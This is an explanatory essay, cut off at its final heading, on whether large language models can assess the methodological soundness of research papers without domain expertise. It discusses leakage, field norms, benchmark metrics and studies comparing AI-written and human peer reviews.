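# Can large language models judge the methods of research papers without domain expertise?

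## What it takes to judge a paper's methods

Most journals and scientific conferences use peer review to check a paper before they publish it. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers who work on similar problems, and they report what they think is wrong with it. The editor uses their reports to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, take "peer" to mean that reviewers and the people they review "have the same or similar competencies".

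Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write such reports too. A model that does this, with or without extra tools, is an AI reviewer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that the AI conference AAAI ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, and that many scientists think these systems lack the expertise to evaluate research at all. That objection applies most directly to judging methodological soundness, meaning whether a study's design, measurements and analysis can support its authors' claim.

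### An invented study

Suppose a team reports that a computer program can diagnose Parkinson's disease from a short recording of brain activity. The team recorded 40 people ten times each, shuffled the 400 recordings, trained the program on 320 of them and tested it on the other 80. It got 94% right. The program seemed to rely on one brain rhythm, so the team put electrodes into the brains of two macaque monkeys and found that the rhythm changed when a drug gave the animals symptoms like those of Parkinson's.

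A reviewer might raise four objections:

- The abstract gives 40 participants, but the table lists 21 patients and 17 healthy volunteers, which makes 38.
- Recordings of the same people appear in both the training data and the test data.
- The introduction cites an earlier trial as finding the rhythm stronger in patients, when that trial found it weaker.
- Two monkeys are very few.

Anyone who can add will catch the participant numbers, since everything needed is in the text. The misreported trial is different, because nothing in the manuscript gives it away. The reviewer has to know the trial or look it up. (A model can look it up too, if someone connects it to a search tool. Fetching documents for a model before it answers goes by the name of retrieval.)

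Shuffling the recordings is the most serious problem. With ten recordings per person, a random shuffle puts nearly everyone in both the training and test sets, so the program can score well by recognising people. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that classifiers learned to recognise people rather than their condition. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured the effect on real Parkinson's data. For voice recordings, splitting by recording instead of by person inflated the AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.11 to 0.20. On a second dataset, from remote patient monitoring, a model that seemed to have modest predictive power did no better for a new patient than predicting the average.

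Catching this takes general knowledge of research methods, such as the need for controls, independent samples and separate test data, but no knowledge of neurology. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage affecting hundreds of papers across 17 fields. Presumably reviewers in the same fields had passed many of these papers, so knowing the field is evidently not enough to catch leakage.

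Applying the rule still takes some thought, because *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) makes an exception where the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence between samples. The shuffled split might have been defensible if the invented team had claimed only to track people it had already recorded, but the team claimed to diagnose new patients. The paper also describes a real histopathology study with this mismatch, which claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested its predictions on patients from the training set.

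### What specialists accept

A sample of two monkeys looks worse to an outsider than to a specialist. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, also used two macaques and justified the number as standard practice in the field. *Gamma oscillations provide a stable geometric scaffold for color representation* calls two animals the standard sample for this kind of experiment. Using two animals is a field norm, which is a practice that specialists in a subfield accept or expect, whether or not outsiders would. Domain expertise consists of knowing such norms, along with a field's literature and its special techniques.

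A norm can be weak, though. Fries and Maris (2021), in *What to do if N is two?*, quote a saying from their field, "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth", and work out what two monkeys establish. Let γ be the share of all monkeys that have the effect. Assume that the statistical test always finds a real effect and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance that all N monkeys test positive is (0.05 + 0.95γ)^N. Setting this equal to the usual 5% threshold and solving for γ gives the lowest share that the data still support. If two monkeys out of two test positive, the researcher can infer only that at least 18% of monkeys have the effect. Inferring that at least half have it takes five monkeys, all testing positive, and inferring at least 90% takes thirty.

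Fries and Maris conclude that a study of two animals supports claims about those two animals, and that journals might as well accept studies of one. So whether "only two monkeys" is a good criticism of the invented paper depends on what the paper claims. Two monkeys are enough to show that the rhythm can change in this way, but if the claim is about monkeys in general, the outsider is making a valid criticism that specialists have got used to overlooking. A reviewer can know what a field accepts without knowing whether a study is sound, and the reverse is also possible.

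Other norms are harder for an outsider to apply. Kim and colleagues describe an AI reviewer that criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for others to reproduce the analysis. The specialist who rated the criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps them internally and nobody expects the authors to release them with a paper like this one.

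Human reviewers make this sort of mistake as well. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* found that 14% of the sets of reviewer comments it examined attacked common, well-supported methods, and suggests that reviewers may often be working outside their expertise. Its example shows how hard it is to judge such comments. A reviewer objected to using Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, on data that were overdispersed, meaning that the counts varied more than the basic method assumes. The study treats this as an attack on an established method, but plenty of statisticians would agree with the reviewer.

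### How much of this is field knowledge?

Judging a paper's methods may take less field knowledge than judging its originality or significance. Langfeldt, Nedeva and colleagues (2019), in *Co-existing Notions of Research Quality*, find that the literature on research quality repeatedly names originality, reliability and value as qualities of good research, and that sound methods belong under reliability. A reviewer has to know what has already been done in a field to judge whether a result is original, and which questions matter there to judge whether it is significant. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues suggest that judging rigour may require only methodological expertise that a wider group of reviewers share, unless the method is specialised or uncommon. If that is right, a model with a good general grasp of method could judge much of a paper's soundness while knowing little about its subject.

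Ibragimova and Fulbright (2024), in *Librarians and information specialists as methodological peer-reviewers*, compared how librarians and subject specialists reviewed 13 literature reviews submitted to a health governance journal. The librarians knew how to search and synthesise literature but did not need to know the topic. They commented on the search strategy in 84% of their reports, compared with 26% of the specialists' reports. They commented on originality in 76% of their reports, compared with 96% for the specialists. When librarians judged part of a manuscript negatively, the specialists judged the same part positively in nearly half of the cases.

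The study is small and covers only one journal. It also shows less than it might seem to, because librarians are trained to search the literature. Although they were outsiders to the topic, they were experts in the method, which is much more than a general scientific education.

There are also reasons to doubt that the argument holds in every field. *On the Rigour of Scientific Writing* (2024) notes that one domain's criteria for rigour may be hard to apply directly in another. According to the 2019 review of research quality, standards of reliability differ too. Experimental scientists care about replication, economists about well-specified models and testability, and humanities scholars about thorough argument. Fields also differ in how far they have standardised their procedures, and *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) says this affects how easily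 anyone can assess rigour in them. An outsider, human or machine, would probably do best where procedures are standard and struggle where good practice is a craft that nobody has written down.

"Without domain expertise" here refers to the model, though it could also describe the person using it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about the Parkinson's study may lack expertise that the chatbot has. The dispute is about what the model knows and whether it can apply that knowledge to a particular paper. A model may have been trained on thousands of papers that used two monkeys and still object to the next one for using only two.

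### Three ways to test a reviewer

Most tests compare an AI review with what human reviewers wrote about the same paper. Often they compare only the verdicts, and verdicts are unstable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and both times one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. A matching score also doesn't show that a model assessed the methods. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues used three models to score 58 articles and compared the results with a university department's ratings. The scores matched the ratings moderately well even when the models were given only titles and abstracts, where a flaw like the shuffled recordings would seldom show.

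Comparing single criticisms works better, but human reviewers mostly raise different points. Kim and colleagues broke the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms, each aimed at one aspect of a paper. Only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another reviewer's report. An AI reviewer that repeated a quarter of a human's points would therefore agree with that human about as often as another human reviewer does. The comparison measures how closely a model's criticisms match a human's, but not whether either reviewer is right.

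Another approach uses known flaws as an answer key. Researchers plant an error in a paper, or they collect papers with documented errors, for example ones that the authors later corrected or withdrew. Planting an error also lets researchers choose which knowledge the test requires. In the Parkinson's study, changing the participant table would test careful reading, while changing the split would test general knowledge of methods. But planted errors may be cruder than the ones scientists really make. A careless insertion can also contradict another sentence in the paper, which a model may notice without understanding the flaw. With documented errors, the model may have seen the correction during training. Researchers also can't use an answer key to grade criticisms that aren't on it.

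Expert ratings fill that gap. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers close to their own expertise. People wrote some of the criticisms and models wrote the rest. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged how significant it was, and if it was at least somewhat significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. It helps to ask these questions separately because a criticism can be accurate and still not worth making, as the particle physics complaint shows.

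Ratings have their own limits. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time. The 86% somewhat overstates their agreement, because most criticisms were correct and two raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, though Gwet's AC1, the study's preferred measure for such lopsided ratings, was 0.82. Experts also apply their field's norms, so a neurophysiologist might rate the criticism "only two monkeys" as incorrect where Fries and Maris would not. And because experts rate only what reviewers wrote, their ratings don't cover flaws that every reviewer missed.

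### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a paper has ten known flaws, and an AI reviewer makes eight criticisms, four of which each match a different known flaw. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of known flaws that the reviewer reports, which here is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's criticisms that are valid. If only matches count as valid, precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%.

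The other four criticisms may be false positives, meaning reported flaws that aren't flaws. But they may also be real flaws that nobody had put on the list. Suppose an expert checks them and finds three correct. Precision is now 7 out of 8, about 88%, and there is one false positive. The detection rate changes as well, since there are now 13 known flaws and the reviewer found 7 of them, or 54%. (That second figure is a little generous, because the reviewer helped to write the list.)

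In the ratings of real reviews that Kim and colleagues collected, AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised were correct 82% of the time, against 84% for those that a human had also raised, a difference small enough to be chance. A test that counted every unmatched criticism as an error would have been wrong about most of them. Scores also depend on what a test counts as valid. In the benchmark that the same team built from its ratings, a criticism counts towards precision only if it is correct, significant and well supported, so an accurate remark about something trivial lowers the score.

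Studies with thousands of criticisms usually use another language model, a model judge, to decide whether a criticism matches a flaw. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms, after checking it against 164 pairs that people had labelled by hand. It agreed with the human labels on 92.7% of those pairs, recognising 87.1% of the true matches and 96.8% of the non-matches.

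Those are good figures, but only about 3.4% of pairs between two human reviewers are true matches. In 1,000 such pairs, the judge would find about 30 of the 34 real matches. It would also report about 31 matches among the other 966 pairs, so roughly half of the matches it reported would be wrong. Kim and colleagues correct for this with a standard statistical method that uses the judge's known error rates to estimate the true share of matches. The method can't identify which individual matches are false.

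## The view that models lack the knowledge to criticise methods

People who hold this view usually begin by pointing out that many criticisms in AI reviews would fit almost any paper. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) quotes one model-written criticism that a paper's focus on pretrained models might limit its use in areas that have none. That applies to a great many papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with text. A specialist would name the competing method that the paper should have tested against, or the dataset on which its approach usually fails, which requires knowing the field. Models may write such general criticisms because they don't know enough to write specific ones.

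*LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in science, argues that a model must fully understand a field's concepts to reliably assess whether the field's methods are appropriate. It adds that models often miss inadequate sample sizes, unsuitable statistical tests and missing controls. Another survey, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this is because models learn mostly from general web pages and only a little from academic writing, so they have less to draw on when a topic is new or obscure.

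There is little evidence for the claim about samples, tests and controls. *LLM4SR* supports it by citing a pilot study, Robertson's *GPT4 is Slightly Helpful for Peer-Review Assistance* (2023). Ten researchers reviewed one another's papers, GPT-4 reviewed nearly all of the same papers, and the authors rated how helpful each review was. Human and GPT-4 reviews both averaged about 3 out of 5. Robertson also altered 20 papers, either by reversing a key claim in the abstract or by making one sentence sound unprofessional, and checked whether GPT-4 noticed. Neither part of the study tested whether a model can spot a small sample or a missing control.

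Better evidence comes from two larger studies, whose teams overlap.

### Four research tasks

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AAAR-1.0*, built a benchmark from four tasks that they think require deep expertise in AI research.

In EquationInference, a model reads the text around a missing equation and decides whether a candidate equation is the right one. The team took real equations from published NLP papers and had GPT-4 write three wrong versions of each. GPT-4 then helped remove sets in which every wrong version used symbols that the paper never defined. Five senior PhD students checked that the remaining equations were grammatical and that the wrong ones looked different from the real one once typeset. This left 1,049 real equations and 3,147 wrong ones. An equation can look different and still be correct, so a few of the "wrong" ones may be right.

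The score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A program that calls every equation correct has a recall of 100% and a precision of 25%, which gives an F1 of 40%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 48%. This poor result is only weak evidence about field knowledge, because Lou and colleagues describe the task as relying mainly on reasoning about the nearby text.

ExperimentDesign is closer to judging methods. Ten experienced AI researchers each read ten papers, listed the main experiments and explained why the authors had run them. A second researcher challenged each list until the two agreed. The model is given only the part of the paper before the experiments, without any sentences that give them away, and proposes its own. GPT-4o then judges which proposals the researchers' list covers, and which items on that list the model proposed.

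The best models, o3-mini and o1-preview, had an F1 of about 30%. o1-preview recovered 39% of the experiments on the list, and 28% of its proposals matched the list. Judging by these figures, models don't seem to know what experiments a paper in their own field needs.

But the team also asked three experts to rate the unmatched proposals for 15 papers. An experiment counted as necessary if reviewers would very probably reject the paper without it. The experts rated as necessary 36% of o1-preview's 71 unmatched proposals, 31% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 59 and 22% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 112. They rated another 37% to 50% as optional and the rest, roughly a quarter, as unrelated to the paper. The precision score had therefore counted as wrong many experiments that the experts considered necessary.

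Some of these proposals may not have been new. For example, the model proposed testing existing systems on WiCE, a dataset for checking claims in Wikipedia, without further training, and the experts rated this necessary. The second item on the researchers' own list is to test existing models on WiCE without further training, so the model judge seems to have missed a match.

### Scoring a list of weaknesses

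PaperWeakness is the task most directly relevant to reviewing. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its submissions and reviews, including those of papers it rejects. Lou and colleagues sampled 1,000 submissions to the 2023 meeting, half accepted and half rejected, spread evenly over 13 subject areas. GPT-4 copied each reviewer's criticisms, which the conference calls weaknesses, word for word. A manual check of 200 cases found that it had missed at most 1% of them. Dropping papers with no weaknesses left 993, with an average of 3.8 reviewers per paper and 4.8 weaknesses per reviewer. The model being tested reads each paper and writes its own list of weaknesses, which is judged against the reviewers' lists.

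Nobody checks whether the model's points are true. Instead, a small program called SentenceBERT turns each weakness into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the strings. The similarity, sim, is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Let the model's weaknesses be p₁ to pₘ, let there be r reviewers, and let gₖⱼ be weakness j on the list of reviewer k, who has nₖ of them. Then:

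S-Precision = (1/m) Σᵢ [ (1/r) Σₖ maxⱼ sim(pᵢ, gₖⱼ) ]

S-Recall = (1/r) Σₖ [ (1/nₖ) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(gₖⱼ, pᵢ) ]

To compute S-Precision, the program matches each weakness the model lists to the closest one on each reviewer's list, then averages the match scores over reviewers and then over weaknesses. S-Recall instead matches each weakness the reviewers list to the closest one on the model's list. S-F1 combines the two.

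Take the invented Parkinson's study again, with two reviewers. Reviewer A objects that the same people appear in the training and test data, and that two monkeys are too few. Reviewer B objects only that the paper misreports an earlier trial. The model makes two points: the shuffled split lets the program recognise people, and the study needs more data. Suppose the similarities are these:

| Model's weakness | A: same people in both sets | A: two monkeys | B: misreported trial |
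|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled split | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| More data | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The shuffled-split point scores 0.9 against reviewer A and 0.2 against reviewer B, an average of 0.55. The request for more data scores 0.5 and 0.3, an average of 0.40. S-Precision is the mean of those two averages, 0.475. For S-Recall, the best matches for the two weaknesses reviewer A listed score 0.9 and 0.5, an average of 0.7, and the best match for the one reviewer B listed scores 0.3. S-Recall is the mean of 0.7 and 0.3, which is 0.5, and S-F1 is 0.49.

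The model has found the paper's worst flaw, the shuffled split, and a human reviewer agrees, but the criticism scores only 0.55 because reviewer B didn't mention it. The request for more data, which would fit thousands of papers, scores not much lower, at 0.40. If neither reviewer had noticed the shuffled split, the model's correct criticism would have scored lower than its vague request for more data.

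A separate measure, ITF-IDF, is meant to catch vagueness. It borrows from a classic formula in search engines that gives less weight to words found in every document. For one weakness on a list of m, in a set of w papers, the score is

log(m/O) × log(w/R)

O is the sum of the weakness's similarities to every weakness on its own list, including itself. R is the sum of its similarities to the most similar weakness on each of the w papers' lists. The program averages the scores over each list and then over all papers.

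Suppose there are eight papers and a list of four weaknesses, and repeats count as 1 and everything else as 0. A weakness that appears once, on one paper's list, has O = 1 and R = 1. Its score, using natural logarithms, is log 4 × log 8, or about 2.9. If it appears for four of the eight papers, the score falls to log 4 × log 2, or about 1.0. If it appears for all eight, R is 8 and log(8/8) is 0, so its specificity and overall scores are both zero.

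This does penalise boilerplate, but it also penalises a reviewer who correctly finds the same flaw in eight papers, and leakage is common enough for that to happen. A list with a single weakness scores zero, however specific that weakness is, because m and O are both 1. The formula also doesn't measure whether an objection is true, so a model could score well by inventing a different false objection for each paper.

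### What the models scored

These are the results that Lou and colleagues report for eight of the models. The similarity scores are multiplied by 100.

| Reviewer | S-Precision | S-Recall | S-F1 | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | not reported | not reported | not reported | 7.69 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 55.5 | 47.7 | 5.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.0 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 5.88 |
| o1-preview | 42.5 | 57.1 | 48.6 | 5.63 |
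| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.0 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 3.91 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 43.2 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 2.60 |
| OLMo-7B | 40.4 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 2.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.8 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 1.17 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 44.6 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 0.98 |

S-F1 is an average similarity, so a score of 48 doesn't mean that a model found 48% of the weaknesses. Every model in the study scores between 42 and 49. OLMo-7B is a small model with seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). On the equation task it scored 14%, while o1-preview scored 46% and calling everything correct would have scored 40%. On PaperWeakness they were only about five points apart. Mistral-7B, which is as small as OLMo-7B, has a higher S-Precision than o1-preview.

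The stronger models do better only on S-Recall, and Lou and colleagues attribute this to longer lists of weaknesses. Because the formula takes the best match, adding a weakness can raise S-Recall but never lower it.

There is also no human score to compare with the models' scores. Suppose a paper has four reviewers and a model copies one reviewer's list word for word. If the best matches with the other three lists average 0.4, close to the models' own S-Precision, the copy scores (1 + 3 × 0.4)/4, or 0.55, on both measures. The copy would then beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by only about six points. Since human reviewers overlap so little, a real reviewer would probably get a similar score.

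The diversity scores are better evidence for the view. Humans score 7.69 and the best model 5.95, and some models hardly vary their criticisms. Lou and colleagues conclude that most of the weaknesses the models identify are vague and lack necessary knowledge of frontier research. More elaborate prompting didn't help. They tried the reviewing method from AI Scientist, a system for automated research, which has GPT-4o reflect on its answers and combine several of them. It scored 2.23 for diversity, well below GPT-4o alone.

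Later work also found that models' criticisms were vague. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) compared reviews by five models with 6,495 human ones, covering 1,683 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, and mapped the concepts in each review as a network. The weaknesses that GPT-4o listed contained 59% fewer concepts than those listed by human reviewers. Human reviewers' networks were 50% larger for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's were less than 6% larger. A reviewer who understood the papers would presumably have had more to say about the weak ones.

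### Judging other people's reviews

The benchmark's fourth task reuses ReviewCritique, a dataset that Du and colleagues built a year earlier. The model plays the meta-reviewer, the senior researcher who reads all the reviews of a paper and decides which comments to trust.

The team collected 100 NLP papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2020 and 2023, with their 380 human reviews, and split the reviews into 11,376 segments, mostly single sentences. Forty NLP researchers, 15 of them with experience as meta-reviewers, chose papers that matched their expertise. They marked a segment as deficient if it was wrong about the paper, offered nothing constructive, was purely subjective or lacked evidence. Two of them independently labelled each paper's segments, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. In the end, they marked 713 segments, or 6.3%, as deficient.

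The models then tried to find the same segments. Claude 3 Opus did best, with an F1 of 22%. It found 42% of the deficient segments, but only 17% of those it flagged were deficient, so a meta-reviewer who trusted it would have discarded about five sound comments for each deficient one. (The team averaged F1 over papers, so it is a little lower than the F1 calculated from those two percentages.) The models did better than flagging every segment, which would give an F1 of roughly 12%, but not by much.

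Du and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus review 20 of the papers. A separate group of experts, who weren't told that models had written the reviews, marked 14% of the segments as deficient. The models gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same average score, 7.43 and 7.47 out of 10, whereas human reviewers gave them 6.41 and 4.81. The models praised the writing of every paper, including the 15% that both the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer had found hard to follow. Two models' reviews of the same paper were also more alike than two people's reviews.

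This evidence makes a fairly strong case that the models of 2024 were bad reviewers. They wrote the same sort of thing about every paper and couldn't tell good papers from weak ones. It's less clear that they reviewed badly because they lacked knowledge of the field.

### From vague criticism to missing knowledge

Of the studies here, Du and colleagues' came closest to measuring missing knowledge directly. They sorted the deficient segments of reviews into 23 types. One type, "inexpert statement", covers needless or irrelevant concerns that show a lack of domain knowledge. It made up 18% of the deficient segments in human reviews and 7% in the models' reviews. The models had more deficient segments overall, so it's fairer to compare shares of all segments. Inexpert statements were about 1.1% of all human segments and 0.9% of the models', and misunderstandings of the paper were 1.4% of both.

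The models' record here may overstate their ability. Du and colleagues think the models avoided expert-level mistakes by staying superficial, and a reviewer who never names a method can't get its details wrong. That is a good reason not to credit the models with expertise, but it isn't direct evidence that they lack the knowledge to criticise methods.

The models did much worse than human reviewers at keeping their requests within a paper's scope. They asked, for example, for extra tasks or for tests in languages other than English. Such requests made up 30% of the models' deficient segments, or about 4% of all they wrote, against 0.3% for human reviewers. A model can know how to test a method in other languages and still fail to see that a particular paper doesn't need it. The models may therefore have made these requests because they didn't know the field's norms, and not because they lacked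 the knowledge to criticise methods.

There is some evidence that the models knew more than their reviews showed. When they judged human reviews, GPT-4 flagged 52% of the inexpert statements, Claude 3 Opus 62% and Gemini 1.5 77%, compared with between 42% and 50% of deficient segments in general. They also flagged so many sound comments that some of these correct flags must be luck. In the ExperimentDesign task, Lou and colleagues also gave models the actual experiments from papers and asked why each was needed. Human judges accepted 76% of o1-preview's explanations, on a sample of 20 papers. A model with no grasp of the field's methods would have struggled to do that.

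Results also depended on how a model read the paper. In the main PaperWeakness results, each model read a paper in pieces of 2,000 or 3,000 words and listed weaknesses for each piece. When GPT-4o read up to 20,000 words at once, enough to cover nearly every paper in full, its S-F1 fell from 47.7 to 45.5, no better than when it read only the first 3,000 words. The drop came from S-Recall, which fell from 55.5 to 48.5.

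Some of that fall may reflect shorter lists. But when Lou and colleagues read the output, they found that models given a whole paper often missed weaknesses because they neglected important sections. Robertson had similarly found in 2023 that GPT-4 detected a reversed claim in the abstract for 70% of papers when it could take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and for 35% with a version that could take in 32,000. GPT-4o's knowledge of machine learning was the same whether it was given a paper whole or in pieces, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

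The choice of field also casts some doubt on this view. Both studies cover only AI research, much of which is free to read online. Lou and colleagues concede that the models may have trained on the papers and reviews in the benchmark. If so, their training data included much of the relevant knowledge, and probably some of the answers, but the models still wrote vague criticisms. However, a model can't necessarily recall or use the text it was trained on.

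Neither study varied what a model knew. To show that missing knowledge causes vague criticism, researchers would have to keep the model, the paper and the instructions the same, supply the knowledge, and see whether the criticisms became more specific. Comparing small models with large ones is a poor substitute, because large models differ in much besides knowledge. That comparison also doesn't fit the view, since Mixtral-8x22B is many times the size of OLMo-7B but has less than half its diversity score.

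A milder version of the view is more plausible. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* that a model may write generic criticisms when it has only the manuscript and lacks the context of the wider literature. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) likewise describes the main difficulty as making criticisms accurate, calibrated and grounded in the manuscript and the relevant literature. On this account, the problem is partly that the model lacks information, which retrieval could provide. This doesn't imply that the model is unable to judge methods.

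The scores are now out of date. Zhuang and colleagues surveyed only work from 2023 and 2024, and the newest model in either benchmark study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. Later models have done much better at finding known flaws. Both test sets are still in use, though, in DIAGPaper, a 2026 reviewing system listed by Wu and colleagues. A newer model may well get a higher S-F1 on PaperWeakness, but it will still lose credit for any sound criticism that the ICLR reviewers of 2023 didn't make.

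## The view that models already review as well as experts

People who hold this view think the fairer test of a model is to compare its review with a human review of the same paper and ask which is better. They don't treat human reviewers' lists of weaknesses as the standard, because human reviewers miss a lot and a model that disagrees with them may be the better reviewer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, ran this comparison against unusually good human reviews, and the AI reviews won almost every time.

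### Paid experts against Claude

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science developed for researchers who want comments on a draft before sending it to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are well paid, read the whole paper without knowing who wrote it, and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week later, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen. The study used all 124 eligible papers submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 reviews; ten papers had two.

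Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it got the anonymised manuscript and rapidPeer's own instructions to reviewers, with no tools. In the tuned condition, it got a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote that prompt before any judging and left the judging criteria out of it. Even in the matched condition, the human reviewers could open supplementary files and Claude couldn't, but Claude may have trained on work that came out after the human reviewers had finished.

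The model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, first decided which of seven areas applied to a paper: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area that applied, and scored each review from 0 to 10. According to a news report on the study, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times. A judge that always picked the first review would therefore give neither side any wins, while one that guessed at random would give each side a win in about a quarter of the pairs.

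*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair of AI and human reviews. Three former journal editors also read ten randomly chosen pairs, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each, and picked the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments. King and Worthington give win rates of 87% to 100% across the editors' verdicts and GPT-5.5's rankings. The lowest rate matches the editors' 26 out of 30, so the AI reviews did at least that well on methods. The AI reviews also cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate.

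These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models know too little to review. Specialists had picked the human reviewers for their knowledge of the subject, and the reviewers had time, money and a reason to do well.

### Does the judge just like AI prose?

A model used as a judge might favor text written by other models, and King and Worthington cite earlier evidence that this can happen. Using a judge from a different company keeps any model from grading its own work, but it doesn't remove preferences that models from different companies share.

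They therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and ran the comparison again. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead, and that they also kept it when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply rewarding tone, layout or length. But rewriting a review doesn't change what the reviewer chose to write about. If GPT-5.5 favors reviews that make many small, specific requests, it would still favor Claude's.

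The editors are a better check because they are people, but they judged only ten pairs. The four judgments that didn't go to the AI could have kept it from a majority in at most two pairs, so it won at least eight of the ten. If it won exactly eight, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate on papers like these is about 44% to 97%. If it won all ten, the interval starts at about 69%. The editors' verdicts make it unlikely that GPT-5.5's preference is due purely to its being a model, but they can't confirm a win rate close to 100%.

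Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds that win rate suspicious in itself, since effects in research are rarely so clean. But a high win rate can come from small differences, because it measures only how consistently one review beats the other. If nearly every AI review is slightly more thorough than its human counterpart, and the judge rewards thoroughness, the AI will win nearly every pair by a small margin. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), which tested reviews by Llama-4, Qwen3 and GPT-5, likewise found that AI reviews can earn high aggregate scores, and recommends using several measures.

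### Better reviews and correct criticisms

GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews when it ranked them overall. Suppose an expert reviewing the invented Parkinson's study spends a page on the shuffled recordings, while the AI review misses the shuffling but makes fifteen accurate smaller points. A judge without the manuscript can't check whether the recordings were shuffled, and may well prefer the longer list.

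King and Worthington repeated the ranking with the full manuscript supplied. Dolan reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders. This answers much of the objection where general knowledge of methods is enough, because the manuscript gives the judge the information needed to recognize that the split was wrong.

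Using GPT-5.5 to check Claude's criticisms doesn't answer the objection about field norms. If Claude criticizes a study for using only two monkeys, and neither model has learned that specialists accept two, GPT-5.5 will accept the criticism. Models trained on much the same text probably have some of the same gaps. The check on incorrect claims has a similar limit, since King and Worthington compared each review's claims with the manuscript. The claim "The study used two monkeys" would pass that check even if two monkeys were enough by the field's standards.

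Specialists in each paper's subject could have caught such mistakes. Erz, who collects other researchers' criticisms of the study, says there are strong signs that the three editors weren't specialists in the papers they judged. He also notes that a model drafted the areas of comparison, although King and Worthington had experts check them, and that the papers were almost all quantitative. King and Worthington do list purely qualitative studies among the submissions, but there seem to have been few. Quantitative work, with its more standard procedures, is also where an outsider should do best. (Erz isn't hostile to AI reviewing. He uses models to check his own papers and thinks they are excellent at it.)

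Specialists did rate the criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues, where the best AI reviewer matched or beat a paper's top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon University. That study also used older models and a tougher human comparison, so the judges don't account for the whole gap between 48.6% and nearly 100%.

A criticism can also be correct but concern a minor part of the paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four conferences on machine learning and language processing. The latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models' criticisms came from deep in the appendix and concerned fine technical details that weren't central to the paper. Reading the appendix closely can be useful,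 because authors often put details there such as how they split their data, and a tired human reviewer may never get that far. But a review full of accurate remarks about minor settings could rank above an expert's review in a head-to-head comparison even if none of the remarks affect the paper's main claim.

### Helpful comments or fatal flaws

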